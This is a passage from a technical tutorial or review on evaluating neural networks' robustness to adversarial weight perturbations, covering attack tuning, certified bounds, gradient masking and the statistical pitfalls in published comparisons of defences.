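1. At each ε, run 100 steps with α = 0.03ε, 0.1ε, 0.3ε and ε. Even the smallest of these has a reach of 3ε, enough for a weight to go to the wrong boundary and then cross the box.
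2. Continue the two most damaging runs to 200 steps, then to 400, with α unchanged. Stop when doubling K lowers accuracy by less than a chosen amount, such as half a percentage point.
3. Repeat the better run with half the step size and twice as many steps. The reach stays the same, so any further damage means that the steps were too coarse.
4. Report α, K, the batch size, the loss after each step and the share of weights at the boundary in each layer.

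Continuing two runs is useful because a run with a large α can be ahead after 100 steps but fall behind later, once noisy weights in the other run have had time to reach the boundary. Keeping α unchanged in the second stage also saves computation, because the attack can continue from step 100 instead of starting again. Results for 100, 200 and 400 steps then take 400 steps in total instead of 700. Under a rule such as α = 1.5ε/K, each new K changes α and requires a new run. Doubling K under that rule makes the steps smaller without increasing the total distance they can cover, so on its own it cannot show that this distance is too short.

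The evaluator should measure the loss on the same images after every step, because the loss on changing batches also varies with each batch's difficulty. A loss that is still climbing at the last step shows the attack stopped too early. A loss that swings up and down suggests α is too large.

A loss curve is informative only about the attack radius used to record it. Durgule concluded that the loss is a poor guide to robustness because two networks had similar final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but robust accuracies of 8% and 68%. However, the losses came from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the networks' accuracies were 73% and 75%, which is consistent with their similar losses.

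The share of weights at the boundary is mainly useful for checking the attack's reach. If the share is zero, the attack has tested a smaller box than the one reported. A high share is harder to interpret because it depends on α. Even a weight with random gradient signs spends a fraction 2/(2ε/α + 1) of a long run at the boundary when ε is a whole multiple of α. This fraction is about 10% for α = 0.1ε and 67% for α = ε, and it is 100% for any α of 2ε or more. A share of 60% is therefore good evidence of consistent gradients when α = 0.1ε, but not when α = ε.

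The step size and number of steps are easiest to check in the last layer, because the loss is convex in its weights. If a last-layer weight finishes inside its interval and has a nonzero gradient over the full set of images, moving it to one of the interval's two ends would increase the loss. If many such weights remain, the attack needs more steps, or smaller steps if batch noise is keeping the weights off the boundary.

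## How close the attack comes to the worst case

Accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might do more damage. A proof gives a lower limit because it bounds the damage from every change in the region, including changes that no attack has tried.

Proofs usually deal with one image at a time. If a proof covers 30% of the test images at some ε, then every network in the box classifies those images correctly, and even a per-example attack cannot break them. For the same box and the same images, this gives

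certified accuracy ≤ per-example worst case ≤ shared worst case ≤ accuracy under a shared attack

Some of the gap between the two ends comes from the middle step, where the definition of the worst case changes. Neither a better attack nor a better proof can remove that part of the gap.

### Gradient damage and random damage

Sun and colleagues found that a single signed step of 0.001 per weight cut the accuracy of ResNet-34 on ImageNet from 72.5% to 22.2%. When they moved every weight by the same amount but drew the signs at random, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Both changed models lie at corners of the same box, equally far from the trained weights. Random signs did serious damage only at ε = 0.01, where they reduced accuracy to 30.3% and the signed step reduced it to 0.1%.

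The ImageNet attack computed its gradient on the same validation images used to measure accuracy, so some of the damage may be specific to those images. On CIFAR-10 the gradient was computed on training images, and accuracy on test images still fell to 36.1% at ε = 0.001. Much of this kind of damage therefore carries over to images the attack has not used.

Random changes do so little because, as mentioned earlier, they are nearly perpendicular to the gradient when there are millions of weights. The squared cosines between any direction and k perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random direction favours no axis, so its squared cosine with the gradient averages 1/k. Sun and colleagues derive the whole distribution. If η is the absolute value of the cosine, and so the size of the random effect as a share of the worst case while the loss is close to linear, its probability density is proportional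 to

(1 − η²)^((k−3)/2)

For a network with 21 million weights, about the size of ResNet-34, η is typically around 0.0002. The chance that a random draw reaches even 1% of the worst case is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰.

This result is for changes of fixed ℓ2 length, but a similar result holds for the corners of a box. The signed step gains ε‖g‖₁, while random signs typically gain or lose about ε‖g‖₂. If the gradient entries are normally distributed, ε‖g‖₂ is about 0.03% of ε‖g‖₁ for 21 million weights. The percentage is higher when a few weights dominate the gradient. For example, it is 10% when 100 entries are equal and the rest are zero.

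Sun and colleagues also tried 10,000 random changes on a language model. Under the linear approximation, the worst-case rise in loss was 0.044, while 99.5% of the random changes altered the loss by less than 0.00007.

Random noise does harm through curvature once it is large enough. If each weight moves up or down by ε at random, the loss rises by ½ε² · tr(H) on average. A tenfold increase in ε therefore multiplies the rise by a hundred, which fits the sudden collapse between 0.001 and 0.01. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, uniform noise of up to 0.005 per weight left ResNet-101 with 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their multi-step attack did about the same damage with a radius of 0.00002, which is 250 times smaller.

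### One step and many steps

A single step may miss much worse corners than the one that left ResNet-34 with 22.2% accuracy. Sun and colleagues prove that the one-step attack finds nearly the largest possible rise in loss when ε is small enough. For the full box, their proof gives

largest rise / one-step rise ≤ 1 + βkε / (2G)

where G is the length of the gradient and β is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The proof assumes that the loss is convex and smooth throughout the region and that the gradient is not zero.

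The limit is of little use at practical radii. For ResNet-34 at ε = 0.001, kε/2 is about 10,500, so the formula guarantees half of the largest rise only if G is at least 10,500 times β. Training makes the gradient small, while the curvature usually stays large in some directions. Experiments are therefore the only real evidence of how far one step falls short of the largest rise.

Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks within the same boxes. In the table, VOC is a collection of photographs in which a network must locate and label objects, scored by mean average precision. Translation is scored by BLEU.

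| Network and task | Radius ε | No attack | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 94.5% | 81.0% | 62.6% |
| Transformer, English–Vietnamese | 0.0005 | 30.64 | 30.03 | 6.66 |
| Detector with ResNet-101, VOC | 0.00005 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Detector with ResNet-101, VOC | 0.0001 | 74.9 | 52.0 | 43.6 |

The translation model looks almost unharmed after one step, yet the same box contains weights that make it nearly useless.

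At the smaller radius on VOC, the multi-step attack did less damage than the one-step attack. Since both search the same box, the worst-case score there is at most 70.8, and the multi-step attack failed to find it. Batch size may explain this. According to their appendix, Zhang and colleagues trained the detector with a batch size of 1, and their multi-step attack normally uses one new batch per step. If the attack kept that batch size, each step followed the signs of the gradient from a single photograph, whereas their one-step attack is defined with the gradient over a whole dataset. This explanation is a guess, because the appendix gives neither the batch size nor the step size of the test attack.

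Noise could also explain the reversal at ε = 0.0001. In a very small box the loss is almost linear, so one accurate gradient is nearly enough and noisy signs only reduce the damage. In a larger box the gradient changes as the weights move, and recomputing it can add more damage than the noise removes. The objective is another possible cause, because a detector's loss combines label errors with position errors, and a higher loss need not mean a lower precision score. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can prevent such a reversal by starting the longer attack from the one-step weights and keeping the most damaging weights found.

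A weak attack can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence. Zhang and colleagues trained a second ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 to resist one-step weight changes in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1. Under a one-step attack of that radius, it scored 94.5% and the ordinary network scored 82.8%. Under the multi-step attack, the scores were 55.3% and 55.1%, so nearly all of the apparent gain at that radius came from the weakness of the one-step attack. Training had apparently removed the damage in the direction that one step explores but left equally bad weights elsewhere in the ball. The defence did help at half the radius, where the second network scored 95.1% under the multi-step attack and the ordinary network scored 89.8%.

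### A limit from above

Without a proof, nobody can tell whether a still better attack would lower these figures further. Tsai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the margin can fall when each weight in one layer moves by at most ε. Let z be the activations entering that layer. The argument follows the error forward through the network:

1. A unit in the changed layer multiplies each activation by a weight that is wrong by at most ε, so its input is wrong by at most ε‖z‖₁.
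2. ReLU cannot enlarge an error, because its slope is never more than 1.
3. If every activation entering the next layer is wrong by at most e, a unit there is wrong by at most e times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Let R be the largest such sum in the layer. Every unit in that layer is then wrong by at most R · e.
4. The same multiplication happens at each later layer. At the end, the gap between the scores of classes y and j changes by at most the current error times ‖W_y − W_j‖₁, where W_y and W_j are the two classes' rows of weights.

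Together these steps give

fall in margin ≤ ε · ‖z‖₁ · (product of R over the layers in between) · ‖W_y − W_j‖₁

When several layers change, the limit is the sum of their contributions, calculated with the largest activations that changes to earlier layers could produce. Tsai and colleagues use column sums in their general formula for this case but row sums in their proof, and only row sums guarantee a valid limit. For example, if two activations are each wrong by e, a unit that adds them with weights of 1 can be wrong by 2e, but each column sums to 1, so column sums would give a limit of only e.

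If only the output layer changes, the gap between the correct score and any other can shrink by at most 2ε‖z‖₁. On a single image, the signed attack reaches this limit for any number of classes, as it did in the worked example with two. The cross-entropy gradient for a class's row is pz, where p is the class's probability, or (p − 1)z if the class is correct. Since ReLU activations are never negative, every nonzero gradient entry is negative in the correct row and positive in the others. The attack therefore lowers the correct score by ε‖z‖₁ and raises every other score by the same amount. With many images, the gradients can differ in sign, so a shared attack generally cannot reach the limit on all of them.

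### Why the limit becomes loose with depth

The proof allows every unit in every layer to have its largest possible error at once, which is not always possible in a real network. For example, if one unit adds two activations and another subtracts the second from the first, the two units cannot both have their largest error, because the sum is most wrong when the activations' errors have the same sign and the difference is most wrong when they have opposite signs.

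A small network shows how the loss of precision builds up. An input of 1 passes through the weights 2 and 1 into two ReLU units, and the attack can change only these two weights. Each middle layer turns activations (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and the margin is the sum of the last two activations.

| Layers in between | Margin | Largest fall for small ε | Proved limit on the fall | Certified radius |
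|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2ε | 2ε | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2ε | 4ε | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4ε | 8ε | 0.75 |
| 4 | 12 | 8ε | 32ε | 0.375 |
| 10 | 96 | 64ε | 2,048ε | 0.047 |

The certified radius is the largest ε at which the limit still proves that the margin is not negative. In every row, the margin can reach zero only at ε = 2, when both of the first weights can fall to zero or below. The network is therefore equally robust at every depth, but the certified radius shrinks by a factor of 32.

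The second row of the table is also a counterexample to a remark by Tsai and colleagues. They state that, for a network with one hidden layer, the limit matches the true worst case if the rows of the hidden layer have equal sums of absolute weights, and if the last layer's weights are all positive and each weight for one class is larger than the corresponding weight for the other. The network in the second row meets these conditions with output rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), yet its limit is twice the true fall. The signs in the hidden layer must also agree, as they do when all its weights are positive.

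The gap grows faster in wider networks. If the weights are random and independent, each layer in between inflates the limit by a factor of about 0.8√n, where n is the number of units in the layer, because the proof adds up errors that would mostly cancel. Inactive ReLU units also widen the gap, since the proof treats them as active. Suppose the MNIST classifier of Tsai and colleagues has weights at their typical size at the start of training, and half its units are active. Under the linear approximation, a change to the first layer could then lower the margin by roughly 500ε, whereas the proved limit is about 60,000ε. For a margin of 10, the proof certifies a radius of about 0.00017, while the linear estimate of the true radius is about 0.02. Training changes the weights, so these figures only indicate the scale.

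### Certificates and the smallest harmful change

Other proofs keep track of more detail than the product of norms. Tsai and colleagues describe an earlier certification method by Weng and colleagues (2020), which computes how far the weights can move while a prediction provably stays the same. It requires an extra optimisation procedure and more computation. Like the other certificates here, it applies to the prediction on a given input, so it does not directly measure the damage one weight change does across a whole dataset.

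Trainers can combine that certificate with interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit, layer by layer. In the small network above, interval bound propagation alone recovers the true radius of 2 at every depth, because it uses the fact that ReLU outputs cannot be negative. That network is an easy case, since its margin is a sum of nonnegative activations. When the last layer has weights of both signs, the intervals lose precision as the product of norms does, because neither method tracks which errors can occur together.

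Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, turn the question round and ask for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. Suppose that the output of one layer has to move by Δu to give the chosen scores. For a single image, the smallest change to that layer's weights is

ΔW = Δu · zᵀ / ‖z‖₂², with length ‖Δu‖₂ / ‖z‖₂

This formula measures Euclidean length, while the signed attack limits the largest change to any single weight, so their results differ. In the earlier two-class output layer, with activations (2, 1) and a margin of 0.9, the shortest change that closes the margin has length 0.285 and moves one weight in each row by 0.18. The signed attack closes the margin by moving each of the four weights by 0.15, which is the smallest possible maximum, but the total length is 0.3.

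The formula is exact if the rest of the network is locally invertible, meaning that nearby outputs can be traced back to unique values at the changed layer. ReLU networks are generally not invertible, and Evans and Tanner obtain only upper limits on the smallest change for them. The formula also covers only one chosen list of scores. For layers before the last, a different list that also changes the label might need a smaller change, so the formula does not guarantee that all smaller changes are harmless.

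Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. They searched for harmful weight changes by training one layer at a time towards a wrong answer, with a penalty on the size of the change. For the last two layers, the formula predicted minimum lengths of 0.104 and 0.105, and the search found changes of length 0.110 and 0.112 that altered the label. None of the changes that altered the label was shorter than predicted. The agreement is close, but the network is tiny and its activations are invertible by design.

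For general networks they prove a limit that depends on the Lipschitz constant Λ, the most that the list of scores can move per unit of weight change. A change Δθ can alter the label only if

margin ≤ √2 · Λ · ‖Δθ‖₂

For a box, √2 becomes 2 and both lengths become ℓ∞ norms. In the output layer, Λ is then ‖z‖₁, which again gives the limit 2ε‖z‖₁. For earlier layers of a linear network, Λ depends on the norm of the product of the later matrices. Tsai and colleagues instead multiply the norms of the individual matrices, which ignores cancellation between layers. In a ten-layer linear network, Evans and Tanner's limit followed the measured changes fairly closely. This advantage may not carry over to ReLU networks, where switching off one unit can remove a path that was cancelling another.

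They also applied the limit to a ResNet-18 that they had trained on CIFAR-10 to misclassify marked images after pruning. For one image with a margin of 2.55, they estimated Λ at about 564, so no weight change shorter than 0.0032 should alter the label. Pruning 10% of the weights made a change of length 0.0020 and did not alter the label. The label first changed when they pruned 17%, which made a change of length 0.0914, about 29 times the limit. Pruning is not designed to find the worst direction, so a weight attack might well alter the label with a change much closer to 0.0032.

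The lower figure is not fully proved either. Evans and Tanner estimate Λ from the slope of the scores at the trained weights, and the slope may be steeper elsewhere in the region. Even if the figure is correct, ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.0032 contains a box with a radius of only about 0.000001. The multi-step attack on ResNet-101 needed 20 times that radius to lower its accuracy by two points, although these are different networks and one figure concerns a single image.

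For the language model Phi-2, they replace the inverse with the local slope. They estimate that reducing the rank of its weight matrices from 2,560 to about 1,900 would leave the outputs unchanged on the samples examined, while the Lipschitz limit allows a reduction only to about 2,100. They treat the 1,900 figure as a measure of sensitivity, not a guarantee.

### When a network only looks robust

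Useful certificates are scarce for large networks, so most evaluations rely on the attack alone and cannot distinguish a broken attack from a robust network. An attack usually breaks because the gradient carries too little information.

The loss can saturate, because an image's gradient shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the correct class. With two classes, the gradient with respect to each score has size 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.000000002 at a margin of 20. A shared attack then keeps raising the loss on images that are already misclassified, as in the earlier three-image example, and gets almost no gradient from those classified correctly with high confidence. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten can cause this without changing any prediction, even in a relative box, where the larger weights give no real protection.

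An evaluator can expose the problem by dividing all the scores by a constant before computing the loss. At a margin of 20, dividing by 10 restores the gradient to 0.12. Another test is to lower the margins directly and count only images the network still classifies correctly. If either change reduces accuracy further, the original result was too favourable.

Gradients can also vanish as they pass back through the layers. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, has a slope of at most 1/4, so twelve sigmoid layers multiply the gradient by at most 4⁻¹², leaving aside the effect of the weights. That is about 0.00000006, the smallest positive number in the common 16-bit format. Taking the sign compensates for a small gradient unless it has rounded to zero. Counting the exact zeros in each layer or repeating the attack in 32 or 64 bits reveals this rounding. Multiplying the loss by a large constant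 before computing the gradient also helps, and it leaves the signs unchanged. If the zeros come from inactive ReLU units instead, higher precision does not help, but a random start may switch some of them on.

The attack fails more completely on quantised weights. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so differentiating through it gives a gradient of zero and the network appears perfectly robust. Updating the rounded weights and rounding again can also fail if the step is too small. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.5, the levels are about 0.071 apart, so a step of 0.0005 always rounds back to the starting value.

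The remedy depends on whether the errors occur before or after rounding. If they occur afterwards and affect the stored levels, as noise in an analogue chip does, the attack should treat the rounded weights as ordinary numbers and not round them again. If they occur before rounding, some of the robustness is real, because a weight far from a rounding threshold keeps its level. But a tiny error can move a weight just below a threshold up a whole level. The attack can find such jumps by computing the gradient at the rounded weights and applying it to an unrounded copy.

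Comparing the gradient with the measured effect of a very small step is not enough to catch these failures. On a flat stretch both are zero, so they agree perfectly. The more useful checks involve changes large enough to leave the flat stretch:

- Random noise within the box should never do more damage than the attack. Nor should rounding the weights, if the rounding errors fit inside the box.
- More steps should do at least as much damage as one, a test that the VOC result at ε = 0.00005 fails.
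- On one image and the output layer alone, the attack should lower the margin by exactly 2ε‖z‖₁ once it has reached the boundary. This also catches mistakes in the code for clipping or signs.
- When ε equals the largest weight of a network without biases, the box contains the all-zero network, so a working attack should bring accuracy down to about the share of a single class.

The last of these tests would help to interpret the accuracy curve of Tsai and colleagues that levels off near 40%. If accuracy stayed near 40% even at a radius that covers the all-zero network, the search would have failed. If it fell to about 10%, the search could still have got stuck at the smaller radii, and the next step would be to restart it from other points in those boxes.

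## Comparing models under the same attack

Researchers mostly use weight PGD to compare networks. In the usual protocol, an evaluator fixes the clipping region, the number of steps K and the step size α, then attacks each network at a series of radii ε and plots robust accuracy against ε. Each network's overall score is the area under its curve (AUC).

Dividing the area by the length of the range gives the average robust accuracy, which is easier to read. It is the accuracy to expect if every radius up to the largest tested is equally likely.

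### Standard and regularised networks

Tsai and colleagues used this protocol to test a loss function that they built from their margin bound:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · B + μ · N

B is the largest fall in margin that the bound allows when every weight can move by up to a chosen training radius, usually 0.01. N is the sum, over all layers, of the largest row sum and the largest column sum of absolute weights. Training with this loss does not involve running the attack. Setting λ and μ to zero gives the standard network.

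On MNIST, the standard network scored 70.32% at ε = 0.001 and 19.01% at ε = 0.005, while the regularised network scored 80.3% and 50.2%. On CIFAR-10, the standard network fell from 58.73% without an attack to 13.08% at ε = 0.001, while a network with λ = 4.5×10⁻⁴ fell only from 47.28% to 36.82%.

These networks were small even for 2021. The CIFAR-10 classifier has two convolutional and three dense layers, and its accuracy of 58.73% is far below the 94% that ordinary ResNets reached at the time. The results are now useful mainly as an example of how such comparisons can go wrong.

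### How the range of radii decides the winner

Tsai and colleagues report that the best MNIST network had about twice the AUC of the standard one. That ratio depends on the largest ε in the sweep. If we join their published MNIST accuracies with straight lines, starting at ε = 0.001, the regularised network has 1.5 times the standard network's AUC when the sweep ends at 0.005, 2.0 times at 0.01 and 2.6 times at 0.02. If both curves stayed flat beyond 0.02, the ratio would approach 4.4 as the sweep was extended.

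A different range can also change the ranking. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the standard network and five regularised ones, all with μ = 10⁻⁴. The areas are in percent × 0.001 and are again calculated from straight lines between the published points. Bold marks the best network in each row.

| Measure | Standard | λ = 4×10⁻⁴ | 4.5×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ | 5.5×10⁻⁴ | 6×10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
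| Accuracy without attack | **58.73%** | 51.10% | 47.28% | 42.71% | 42.79% | 38.17% |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.001 | 13.08% | 33.90% | 36.82% | **38.68%** | 32.90% | 30.21% |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.0025 | 10.00% | 11.58% | 16.53% | 11.50% | 17.10% | **17.55%** |
| Area up to 0.001 | 35.9 | **42.5** | 42.1 | 40.7 | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| Area up to 0.0025 | 51.7 | 72.9 | **79.6** | 77.0 | 72.8 | 69.1 |

A different network does best on each of the five measures. The network with λ = 6×10⁻⁴ has a smaller area than the standard network up to a radius of 0.001, but a much larger one up to 0.0025. The order changes at a radius of about 0.0011.

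Even this comparison relies on a guess, because Tsai and colleagues tested no radius between 0 and 0.001, where the standard network loses nearly all its accuracy. If robust accuracy never rises with ε, the area under the standard network's curve over that interval could be anywhere from 13.1 to 58.7, and the area for λ = 6×10⁻⁴ anywhere from 30.2 to 38.2. An evaluator should place most of the radii where the curves are steep, because a few evenly spaced radii can miss the whole drop in accuracy.

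A sweep from 0 to 0.02 is too wide for the standard MNIST network, because half the weight in the average robust accuracy goes to radii above 0.01, where the network has already failed completely. The evaluator should choose the range before seeing the results, preferably based on the errors the network will face. If a chip's error radius is usually near 0.001 and seldom above 0.002, a weighted average with most of its weight near 0.001 is more informative than the plain area.

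### Clean accuracy and chance

The area also includes the accuracy a network would get by guessing. On CIFAR-10, this chance level of 10% contributes an area of 25 between 0 and 0.0025, almost half of the standard network's 51.7. Subtracting 25 from both areas raises the best regularised network's area from 1.5 to 2.0 times the standard network's.

Clean accuracy, which is accuracy without an attack, affects the whole curve. The network with λ = 4.5×10⁻⁴ loses 11.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 23.7 points at ε = 0.001. If some chips suffered the worst case at that radius and the rest had no errors, the regularised network would have the higher average accuracy only if more than about one third of the chips suffered the worst case. Random errors almost never come close to the worst case, so this trade makes sense only for someone who expects a deliberate attack or needs a guarantee.

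Evaluators sometimes correct for clean accuracy by reporting the attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that the attack changes. This rate can make a worse network look better. Suppose a test set has 60 easy images, 30 borderline ones and 10 that no network gets right. One network classifies the easy and borderline images correctly but misclassifies the borderline ones under attack, so its attack success rate is 33%. Another classifies only the easy images correctly, and the attack changes none of those answers, so its rate is 0%. Both have a robust accuracy of 60%, but the first has a clean accuracy of 90% and the second only 60%.

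A comparison is safer if it includes both clean and robust accuracy, along with a standard network that has the same clean accuracy as the regularised one. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, training of the standard network could be stopped at about 47% clean accuracy. If this network were as robust as the one with λ = 4.5×10⁻⁴, the regularisation would have had no advantage over stopping early.

### Attacking inputs and weights together

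In their study of joint attacks, Tsai and colleagues extended the accuracy curve to two dimensions. Their attack changes the image X and the weights V at the same time:

X(t+1) = Clip( X(t) + α_X · sign(∇X L(V(t), X(t), y)) )

V(t+1) = Clip( V(t) + α_W · sign(∇V L(V(t), X(t), y)) )

The pixel and weight updates both use the gradients at the current image and weights, and each clips to its own box. Tsai and colleagues repeated the attack for many pairs of pixel and weight radii and plotted contours of equal accuracy. The attack is ordinary PGD on inputs along the edge of the plot where the weight radius is zero, and weight PGD along the edge where the pixel radius is zero. With two radii, the AUC becomes the volume under the accuracy surface.

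The comparison covered six small MNIST networks. One had standard training, and another was trained with penalties aimed mainly at weight changes. A third was trained on images that PGD had altered by up to 0.09 per pixel (adversarial training), and two more combined adversarial training with a penalty on sensitivity to weights. The last was trained with penalties for larger changes to both inputs and weights.

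The adversarially trained network resisted altered images but was less robust to weight changes than the standard network, so a good score against input attacks is not evidence of robustness to weight attacks. Adding the weight penalty to adversarial training raised the AUC by about 24% in the better of the two networks, which also scored higher than the network trained with penalties alone.

The networks did not share one training procedure, which weakens the comparison. Tsai and colleagues trained the standard network for 300 epochs with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 50, but their description does not cover the three adversarially trained networks. Some of the difference in weight robustness could therefore come from the optimiser or the length of training. An absolute box also allows a larger relative change in a network with smaller weights, so it affects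 the networks differently if adversarial training changes the typical size of the weights.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, found a similar effect in a small convolutional network on MNIST. They set randomly chosen weights to zero, 10% more at each stage. Accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates in adversarially trained networks, and the gap became clear above 20% faults. Differences in weight scale cannot explain this result, because zeroing a weight removes all of it, whatever its size. However, the adversarially trained networks had five extra epochs of training, which could explain it. Because the faults were random, the experiment only indirectly supports a finding about worst-case changes.

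Averaging a map into a single AUC adds another arbitrary choice, the relative lengths of its two axes. Suppose network P has 90% accuracy for weight radii up to 0.005 and 10% beyond, regardless of the pixel radius. Network Q has 90% accuracy for pixel radii up to 0.1 and 10% beyond, regardless of the weight radius. On a map that runs to 0.01 for weights and 0.2 for pixels, both average 50%. Doubling the weight axis to 0.02 lowers P's average to 30% but leaves Q's at 50%.

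### How much results vary between runs

Dangarikar and Merkel trained and tested each kind of network five times. For unpruned, adversarially trained networks with 40% of the weights at zero, the mean accuracy was 70.4% and the standard deviation was 31.1 points. Even the mean of five runs has a standard error of about 14 points, so a single run would give almost no evidence about which training method is better.

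The appendix to Tsai and colleagues' paper on weight attacks contains an accidental test of the same thing. They compared their norm penalty N with two common penalties, L1 and L2 weight decay, and each experiment included runs with μ = 0, which removes the penalty. These runs should therefore produce the same kind of network in all three experiments. The table shows their test accuracy under attack, with each network trained on 1,000 images.

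| Training radius | Attack radius | Norm-penalty experiment | L1 experiment | L2 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 67.93% | 68.57% | 68.13% |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 55.11% | 43.50% | 52.85% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 67.95% | 38.34% | 65.78% |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 55.49% | 27.83% | 47.58% |

Unless Tsai and colleagues changed a setting without reporting it, chance alone moved accuracy by as much as 30 points. The best value of μ improved accuracy by only about 6 or 7 points with a training radius of 0.01. At its best setting, L2 weight decay did nearly as well as the norm penalty, with 74.72% accuracy compared with 75.10% at an attack radius of 0.001. These runs cannot show that the norm penalty makes a network more robust than weight decay does.

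The CIFAR-10 results look noisy too. At ε = 0.0025, accuracy is 16.53% for λ = 4.5×10⁻⁴, 11.50% for 5×10⁻⁴ and 17.10% for 5.5×10⁻⁴. If λ were causing these differences, accuracy would be unlikely to fall and recover over such a narrow range. The much larger gap between the standard and regularised networks at ε = 0.001 is harder to attribute to chance, but repeated training runs are needed to confirm it too.

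To measure how much a training method's results vary, the evaluator has to retrain the network with new seeds, because restarting the attack reuses the same trained network. The evaluator should average over the seeds and report the spread. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points between seeds, the difference between two methods' mean accuracies, with five seeds each, has a standard error of about 3.8 points.

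Choosing the best setting after looking at the test results makes this worse. Among six equally good networks with normally distributed scores, the highest score will average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. Tsai and colleagues show a fine grid of λ and μ scored by test accuracy under attack, and do not describe a separate validation set. An evaluator should choose the settings on validation images and use the test images only for the final comparison.

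### Equal search, scale and training

In a fair comparison, every network gets the same region and the same search effort, and α is tuned separately for each network by the procedure described earlier. Using the same α for all of them can favour the network on which that α works badly.

The region should also account for weight scale, because rescaling can change a network's score in an absolute box without changing its function. Tsai and colleagues found that the weights of the regularised MNIST network were more concentrated around zero than those of the standard one, so a radius of 0.01 is a larger change relative to a typical weight in the regularised network. The absolute box probably disadvantaged that network, so its higher score is not simply a result of larger weights.

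Their quantisation test supports the same conclusion. Rounding the weights to 2 bits lowered the standard network's accuracy by 85.14 points and the regularised network's by 28.71. If the rounding levels are spaced according to the largest weight, as in the scheme described earlier, the rounding errors scale with the weights. Tsai and colleagues do not describe their scheme, so the test is only suggestive.

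Training time is easier to equalise. An epoch took 6.69 seconds with the regularised loss and 5.125 seconds with the standard loss. The standard network could have trained for 26 epochs in the time the regularised network took to train for 20.

However, more training may not help the standard network. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens (pieces of text). They then added random noise to the weights, with the same spread for every amount of training. The more tokens a model had seen, the more the noise raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. With enough noise, the models trained longest did worse than models trained less, although they did better without noise.

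A model can look fragile because it trained on more data. Training the models with equal data and compute rules out that explanation. If nobody can retrain them, an evaluator can at least test saved checkpoints from several stages of training to see whether the models' ranking holds.

### Defences tested in 2026

Recent evaluations meet some of these conditions. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) tests a defence called ParDef against several weight attacks, including PGD in an absolute box with radii from 1/255 to 16/255. ParDef shuffles and rescales a network's channels without changing its function, stores the weights in an error-correcting code, and averages predictions over several noisy copies of the network, all without retraining.

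They used five random seeds for the defence and the attack, and designed attacks specifically for the defence. For example, their attack on the noisy copies averages gradients over several draws of the noise. Their strongest PGD attack also accounts for the rescaled channels. In all six combinations of network and dataset, it broke more images at a radius of 8/255 than a version adapted only to the noise and rounding.

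Duan and colleagues report attack success rates on the images that each network classified correctly before the attack. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of these answers that stay correct after the attack gives an estimate of robust accuracy. The estimate leaves out any wrong answers that the attack corrects. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the undefended network first and the defended one second, under the strongest PGD attack.

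| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Estimated robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 92.9%, 91.2% | 20.4%, 9.8% | 74.0%, 82.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 15.1% | 72.0%, 77.7% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 67.0%, 62.1% | 29.6%, 11.7% | 47.2%, 54.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 72.4%, 67.1% | 25.7%, 24.4% | 53.8%, 50.7% |
| ResNet32, Tiny-ImageNet | 53.9%, 51.5% | 59.1%, 18.2% | 22.1%, 42.1% |
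| VGG16, Tiny-ImageNet | 61.3%, 57.4% | 50.4%, 20.3% | 30.4%, 45.8% |

The defence helps in five of the six cases. The exception is VGG16 on CIFAR-100, where the defence slightly lowers the attack's success rate but also lowers the estimated robust accuracy by three points, because it removes more correct answers than it saves.

The attack itself may be weak. Without a defence, ResNet32 kept about 80% of its correct CIFAR-10 answers at a radius of 8/255, or 0.031. Sun and colleagues cut ResNet-34's accuracy on the same dataset to 36.1% with a single step of 0.001. The same radius should damage ResNet32 less, because it has only about half a million weights, against 21 million for ResNet-34. But a radius 31 times as large should still make it lose more than about 20% of its correct answers.

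Rounding could be the cause, because the attack rounds the weights to 8-bit levels after every update, which may erase small steps. Duan and colleagues give neither α nor the number of steps in their description of the attack, so readers can't rule this out. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same radius would be a quick check.

Rescaling channels also complicates the comparison, because it can change the worst case in an absolute box. Shuffling channels doesn't have this effect, since every weight has the same allowance wherever it is stored. For ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, a PGD attack had a success rate of 33.4% without shuffling and rescaling and 15.7% with them. Part of that reduction may have occurred only because ε stayed fixed while the weights changed size. Repeating the attack with a relative box would show how much of the reduction remains.

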